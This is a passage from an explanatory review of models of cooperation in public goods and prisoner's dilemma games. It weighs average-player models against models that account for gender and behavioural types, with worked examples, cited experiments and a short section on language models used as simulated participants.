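The population's path depends only on where it starts and on these two averages. If the average b is below 1, contributions settle at (average a) / (1 − average b). To use made-up numbers, suppose half the players are free-riders and the other half are conditional cooperators with a = 2 and b = 0.8. The population then follows the same path as one in which everyone has a = 1 and b = 0.4, and settles at 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 points.

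A model that assumes every player gives the average of 1.67 points predicts the total correctly but no individual's contribution, since half of this population ends up giving nothing and the other half gives 3.33.

If a share q of the population are women, the average a is q times the women's average plus (1 − q) times the men's, and the same holds for b. A homogeneous model can therefore be exact even if men and women behave very differently, as long as q stays the same. If q changes, the modeller needs to recalculate the averages.

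The result requires each player's contribution to change linearly with what the others give. This can't hold everywhere, because players can't give less than zero or more than their endowment. It also fails for hump-shaped contributors, who give less once the others give a lot.

Evolutionary models give similar results. Chen and colleagues divided a population into two fixed types, "just like male and female individuals". One type earns more from every interaction and is slower to switch between cooperating and defecting. This division affects how quickly the share of cooperators changes, but not the levels at which it can stabilise. The extra earnings multiply the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors by the same factor, so whichever behaviour was more successful remains so.

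A model can treat all players as alike only if cooperators and defectors always contain the same mix of types. In a real population, the two mixes would become different over time. If cooperation were declining, slow switchers would make up a growing share of the remaining cooperators, and because they also earn more, cooperation would look more successful than it is. Even in the original model, when the population is small enough for luck to matter, the types affect whether cooperation takes over as well as how fast the population changes. In simulations that started with 80 cooperators among 100 players, cooperation was less likely to take over if more players had the higher earnings.

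Differences in payoffs can also average out. Amaral and Javarone (2020), in *Heterogeneity in evolutionary games*, added small random amounts to the payoffs, averaging zero and redrawn for each interaction. If everyone can meet everyone and players' chances of switching strategies rise linearly with the payoffs, the population evolves on average as if the random amounts were absent.

The same noise affected cooperation on a grid, where each of 10,000 simulated players met only four neighbours. With R = 1 and P = S = 0, cooperation died out without noise once the temptation T reached about 1.04, but noise allowed it to survive at somewhat higher temptations. These payoffs fluctuated constantly, so they are a poor stand-in for a lasting difference such as gender. Still, the results show that the same average payoffs can lead to different outcomes when players meet only a few others.

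### Where small groups break the average

Most public goods experiments put people in small groups, and a player who responds to others responds to that group. Take the same population of half free-riders and half conditional cooperators, divide it at random into fixed groups of four, and let everyone respond to their own group's last average. A group with k conditional cooperators settles at

0.5k / (1 − 0.2k) points.

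| Conditional cooperators in the group | Share of groups | Average contribution in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 38% | 1.67 |
| 3 | 25% | 3.75 |
| 4 | 6% | 10 |

The average over all groups is 2.34 points, about 40% more than the 1.67 that the average-player model predicts. If conditional cooperators were grouped only with one another, half the groups would settle at 10 points and half at zero, for an average of 5. The players and their rules are the same in all three cases.

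Each further conditional cooperator who replaces a free-rider raises contributions by more than the last, because the conditional cooperators already in the group are encouraged to give more too. Groups with four conditional cooperators therefore gain more than groups with none lose. Only one group in sixteen has four, but these groups supply more than a quarter of all contributions.

An average-player model can predict the second round perfectly and still be far off by the tenth. If every group starts with an average of 5 points, the overall average in the next round is 3 whether the groups are random, sorted or merged into one population, because each conditional cooperator gives 6 and each free-rider gives nothing. One round later, the average is 2.2 in the merged population, 2.5 in random groups of four and 3.4 in sorted groups.

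The error also shrinks as groups grow, because large random groups all have nearly the same mix of players. Groups of 20 settle at 1.77 on average and groups of 100 at 1.69. The error is smaller too when players respond less to others. If b were 0.5 instead of 0.8, groups of four would settle at 1.49 and the average-player model would predict 1.33, an error of about a tenth.

To add gender to the model, suppose that 30% of men and 10% of women are free-riders, close to the shares in the Munich experiment, and that everyone else is a conditional cooperator with the same a and b as before. Suppose also that half the population are women and that nobody responds to anyone's gender.

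| How players interact | Women give | Men give | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone responds to the whole population | 5.00 | 3.89 | 4.44 |
| Random groups of four | 6.64 | 5.17 | 5.90 |
| Same-sex groups of four | 7.74 | 4.43 | 6.09 |
| Groups sorted by type | 9.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 |

Separating men from women raises the overall average by only 0.18 points, while separating free-riders from conditional cooperators raises it by 2.1. Same-sex groups do little to separate these two types because gender only weakly predicts a player's type. A modeller who wants the total could ignore gender here with little harm, but would still need to account for types.

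The gap between men and women more than doubles, from 1.5 points in random groups to 3.3 in same-sex groups, although every man and every woman follows the same rule in both. An experimenter who ran repeated games only in same-sex groups could mistake the 3.3-point gap for a large difference in individual generosity, when much of it comes from grouping people by sex.

### High and low paths in Honduras

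The Honduran experiment had the conditions for such a divergence because its groups of five were random and fixed. Papamichalis and colleagues report that contributions split early into a high and a low path, and that few players switched paths later.

The average contribution fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, but the decline was uneven across players. The variance between players rose by nearly a quarter. The number giving nothing grew from 165 to 224, while the number giving all 12 lempiras stayed between about 218 and 237. In a statistical model that assigned each player to one of two hidden states in each round, the average contribution was 4.1 lempiras in the low state and 9.1 in the high one. From one round to the next, 99% of players in the low state and 97% of those in the high state remained in that state.

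Actual contributions were less stable than these hidden states. Of the players who initially gave more than the first-round average, 31% gave less than that average in the last round, while 18% of those who started below it finished above it.

The paper refers to groups in its title but estimates the two paths for individual players and whole villages. The split may therefore have arisen because groups led their members to give more or less, as in the worked example, or because generous and ungenerous people stayed as they were. The researchers attribute most of the variation their models leave unexplained to individuals, which favours the second explanation, but some of their estimates of how strongly players responded to their group favour the first. Comparing the spread between groups in the last round with the spread that random assignment alone would produce could help to distinguish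 the two explanations.

Their evidence of a critical mass has the same problem. A village was more likely than not to finish with high contributions if at least 60% of its players began by giving more than 5.75 lempiras. But each village supplied only 15 to 20 players, in three or four groups that did not interact. A village with many generous people would start and finish with high contributions even if no player influenced another.

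The researchers also call 5.75 lempiras a tipping point, but their estimate shows the opposite pattern. Players who gave less than that tended to give more in the next round, and players who gave more tended to give less. At a tipping point, contributions would move away from that amount. They would be expected to move towards it if each player's contributions fluctuate around a personal norm, since an unusually large contribution is usually followed by a smaller one. Sorting players by their ten-round histories does not show that they form distinct groups either. Two clusters fitted better than three or more, but the measure of fit cannot compare two clusters with one, so the players may lie along a continuous range.

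Papamichalis and colleagues tested a homogeneous model against these data. In it, all players copy one another by the same rule and differ only in whether they currently give a high or a low amount. The best-fitting version predicted that 36% of players who started high would end low, close to the actual 31%. It also predicted that 35% of those who started low would end high, about twice the actual 18%. A natural explanation for this error is that some players are reluctant to give whatever happens around them, and the model doesn't include such players.

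The researchers' theoretical model starts with players who all give the same amount but can then divide into high and low contributors. This happens because the researchers assume that people dislike giving the same amount as everyone else. That is an odd assumption for a game in which conditional cooperation is so common, and it is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own conclusion that players adjust towards their group. Still, the model is a useful warning that a split in behaviour doesn't prove that the players differed from the outset.

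### When players respond to their partner's gender

So far, players have reacted only to contributions. If they also react to a partner's gender, a population's cooperation rate depends on how often men and women meet. Call women's cooperation rate with women ww, women's with men wm, men's with women mw, and men's with men mm. In a large population with a share q of women and random pairing, a player and partner are both women with probability q², both men with probability (1 − q)², and a woman facing a man or a man facing a woman with probability q(1 − q) each. The overall cooperation rate is

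q² × ww + q(1 − q) × (wm + mw) + (1 − q)² × mm.

The rates in Bazazi and colleagues' gender-label experiment were 0.69, 0.38, 0.54 and 0.40, in that order. The table compares them with 0.46, 0.555, 0.445 and 0.54, a set of rates that reproduces both gaps in the older meta-analysis, in which pairs of men cooperated more than pairs of women.

| Share of women | Label experiment, random pairs | Label experiment, same-sex pairs | Meta-analysis pattern, random pairs |
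|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% | 54% |
| 25% | 44% | 47% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 54.5% | 50% |
| 75% | 59% | 62% | 48% |
| 100% | 69% | 69% | 46% |

A homogeneous model with a cooperation rate of 50% would describe both evenly mixed populations under random pairing, but it would not show that adding women raises cooperation in one and lowers it in the other. The difference in cooperation between an all-female and an all-male population is ww − mm, so the all-male population cooperates more if pairs of men cooperate more than pairs of women. If mixed pairs cooperated more than either kind of same-sex pair, cooperation would first rise and then fall as the share of women grew from none to all.

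Who meets whom matters under a narrower condition. Moving from random to same-sex pairing changes the overall rate by

q(1 − q) × (ww + mm − wm − mw).

With the label experiment's rates, this comes to 4.25 points in an evenly mixed population. With the meta-analysis pattern, it is zero. Pairing makes no difference if a player's own gender and the partner's gender each add a fixed amount to cooperation, regardless of the other. The meta-analysis rates happen to meet this condition, but in the label experiment the partner's gender affected women's cooperation much more than men's.

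These figures are only as reliable as the rates used to calculate them. The first set of rates comes from a single experiment, and the second is one of many that would fit the meta-analysis. The calculation also holds the rates fixed. In a population where women met mostly women and found them cooperative, expectations would probably change, and so would the rates.

Laruelle and Rocha (2022), in *Discrimination in Heterogeneous Games*, studied players who care only about their payoffs. The players all have the same abilities and payoffs but belong to visibly different types. They found that treating partners differently by type can be stable in games like the snowdrift game, where a player does best by doing the opposite of the partner, but not in coordination games, where both players want to match. However many types there are, players treat them in at most three ways: always cooperating,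 never cooperating, or cooperating with one intermediate probability.

The argument assumes, unusually, that players can see their partner's type but do not know their own. Suppose everyone always cooperates with Blues and seldom with Greens. If my partner is Blue, one Blue is already accounted for, so I am slightly less likely to be Blue, and my partner is slightly less likely to cooperate with me. In a snowdrift game that gives me a reason to cooperate, as the custom requires. This incentive is tiny in a large population, and the assumption does not hold for gender, because people know their own.

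When players know each other's gender, mixed pairs can support a much stronger custom. If women always cooperate with men in a snowdrift game and men always defect against women, neither side can gain by changing alone, and the reverse custom is equally stable. This resembles the experiments on volunteering, where expecting women to volunteer gave men a reason to wait. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no such custom is stable among purely selfish players, because defecting gives a higher payoff against any partner.

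### Models with several kinds of player

Other researchers give players different rules or resources instead of assuming that they are all alike. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) simulated four of the types that experimenters have identified: players who always contribute everything, players who never contribute, conditional cooperators who match the others' average, and hump-shaped contributors, who match it up to half the endowment and then cut back as the others give more. Players formed random groups, and more successful types became more common over 50,000 generations.

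In one set of simulations, the group's benefit rose steeply around the point where members gave half their endowments, much as a hunt succeeds only if enough people join. The outcome depended heavily on group size:

| Group size | Most common type | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Conditional cooperators (96%) | High |
| 12 | Hump-shaped (56%), with 23% always contributing | 56% |
| 16 | Never contribute (49%) | 5% |

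Hump-shaped contributors exploit generous groups, but when Otsubo and colleagues removed them, players who never contribute took over in groups of nine or more. The reason is clearest when the group gets nothing unless its average contribution exceeds half of the endowment. Hump-shaped players can never pass this threshold by themselves, but they always pass it when joined by one unconditional cooperator, who always contributes. In a group of twelve, the eleven hump-shaped players then settle at contributing about 48% of their endowments, and the group average is 52%. They exploit the unconditional cooperator, but that player earns enough from getting the group past the threshold to survive.

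The result holds only if hump-shaped players start cutting back no earlier than the point where the group succeeds. If they cut back too soon, they do badly and can undermine cooperation. Nobody has yet established whether real people adjust this way. The model does not include gender, and the Munich experiment had too few hump-shaped contributors to add them reliably.

Players can also share a rule but differ in what they have. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) reports on 16 versions of a repeated public goods game, with more than 1,600 participants in total. In the two-player games, the pair had 48 coins per round, divided either equally or 36 to 12. In the versions where the benefit grew steadily with contributions, the multiplier on each player's contributions averaged 1.6, but in some versions it was 1.9 for one player and 1.3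 for the other. The average player had 24 coins and a multiplier of 1.6 in all of these versions.

If both players contribute everything, each earns 38.4 when they are equal, 42 when the richer player has the higher multiplier, and 34.8 when the richer player has the lower one. A model of the average player would predict the same earnings in all three cases. Earnings differ because each player's coins are multiplied by that player's own multiplier, so the total is larger when the player with more coins also has the higher multiplier.

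Players' behaviour increased the difference. They gave about 70% of their coins when they were equal or when the richer player was more productive, and about 55% when the richer player was less productive. Both players gave everything in 43.5% of rounds when the richer player was more productive, and in 18.3% when the richer player was less productive. The pair gained most when the more productive player started with more coins.

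That advantage disappeared when the group had to reach a threshold to earn a fixed reward. Pairs with unequal endowments reached it less often, whether or not the richer player was more productive. They had particular trouble in the early rounds, probably because there was no obvious fair way to share the cost, since contributing equal amounts and contributing equal proportions of their endowments can both seem fair.

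Wang and colleagues then fitted a learning model to the results. Its players all share the same preferences, including a dislike of unequal contributions, and respond to what their partner last gave. The model still reproduces many of the differences between treatments, although it needs different settings for the steady and the threshold games. A model can therefore give all players the same motives while allowing for differences in their circumstances. This could matter for gender where men and women control different amounts of money, but the researchers did not model men and women separately.

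Almost none of the models of mixed populations have been fitted to data on gender. Chen and colleagues mention men and women only as an example of two types, and Laruelle and Rocha's types have no particular meaning. The models show how differences between players could affect outcomes, but not whether men and women differ in the right way, or by enough, to have those effects.

### Language models as simulated participants

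Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants, which again raises the question of whether matching the average player is enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three such models cooperated at least as much as a typical person in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones. Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%. Phi's two rates were close to the human ones but reversed, which shows why matching an average is not enough. Models of this size are far weaker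 than the best current ones, so these results are little evidence of what a leading model could do.

Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, tried to reproduce differences between people by giving models long life stories. They studied political party, not gender, in dictator and trust games. Among human participants in one dictator game, American Democrats gave 2.46 more to a fellow Democrat than to a Republican, and Republicans favoured their own side by 2.33. One model produced gaps of 2.60 and 2.16 when given life stories, and 2.21 and 1.71 when given only a list of demographic answers. The life stories did not help in every comparison, and party loyalty may be easier to imitate than gender because the human gaps are large and people often write about them. A simulation would need to be very precise to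 reproduce a four-point gender gap in cooperation.

### Gender or behavioural types?

Amaral and Javarone, who study differences between players, accept that many models can safely leave those differences out. Each distinction added to a model requires more data, and a poorly measured distinction makes predictions worse.

For gender, it is possible to say how much data is enough. Suppose a researcher has observed n women and n men and wants to predict the average cooperation of future women and men in the same game. Using a single average for everyone ignores a real gap, while using two averages adds noise because each rests on half the data. On average, the two separate figures predict better only if the true gap is larger than the standard error of the measured one. In terms of the effect size, that means

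n > 2 / d².

If women's and men's cooperation rates differ by 4 percentage points around an average of 50%, accounting for players' gender improves predictions only with data from more than about 310 women and 310 men. Accounting for the partner's gender can improve predictions with far less data. If players cooperate 23 points more with partners labelled female than with partners labelled male, as in the label experiment, about ten independent choices for each label are enough.

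Even with unlimited data, a player's gender barely helps predict what that player will do. In Capraro's anonymous games, it would account for roughly 0.2% of the variation between people. Gender is more useful for predicting how large groups behave, but the effect is still modest. If women cooperate 4.5 percentage points more than men, raising their share of a group from 35% to 65% would raise average cooperation by 1.35 points, too little to notice in a sample of a few hundred.

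Behavioural type tells us much more than gender about how much a player will contribute. In the Munich experiment, the four types accounted for almost seven times as much of the variation in players' unconditional contributions as gender did. In Honduras, Papamichalis and colleagues compared early behaviour and gender directly in one of their models. Starting with a high contribution multiplied the odds of a high contribution in a later round by about 88, while being a man multiplied them by 1.33.

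*Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016) reports a similar result. Its 541 participants made 8,366 choices in games with randomly varied payoffs. They fell into a small number of consistent types, but men's and women's cooperation rates did not differ significantly. A sample of that size could miss a gap of a few points, though behavior clearly differed more between types than between men and women.

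In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested which descriptions of people help a language model predict the results of public goods games with new rules and new players. They scored the predictions on a scale where zero is an uninformed guess and 100 is as close to the results as a second human sample would come.

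| What the language model learned about each simulated player | Score |
|---|---|
| How sharply the person cuts contributions after others behave badly | 65.5 |
| Every behavioural feature the researchers could identify | 62.5 |
| Nothing | −1.0 |
| A socio-demographic life story | −8.7 |

A single behavioural trait did as well as a full profile. That trait is close to the strength of a player's response to others, which is b in the worked example. The comparison with life stories is not entirely fair, because the behavioural descriptions came from people who had played similar games, whereas the life stories came from respondents to an election survey. But in a study by Binz and colleagues, which Na and colleagues cite, participants' own demographic and questionnaire answers also did little to improve predictions of individual choices.

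Besides being rough labels, types take more work to collect than gender, which a researcher can learn with a single question. To assign people a type, the researcher has to observe their behaviour or have them fill in a contribution schedule. Na and colleagues also found that using behavioural descriptions from one kind of game to predict behaviour in another could give worse predictions than using no description.

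Whether player types or gender is the better choice therefore depends on what the model predicts. For a repeated game in small groups, a model needs types, because the mix within each group determines whether cooperation lasts, and gender is a poor guide to that mix. For a one-shot game among strangers who can see one another, the partner's gender may matter more than any type measured in anonymous play. If nobody has measured types, gender can still improve a forecast slightly when the share of women is about to change and the researcher has a reliable estimate of the gender gap in cooperation for that game and population.
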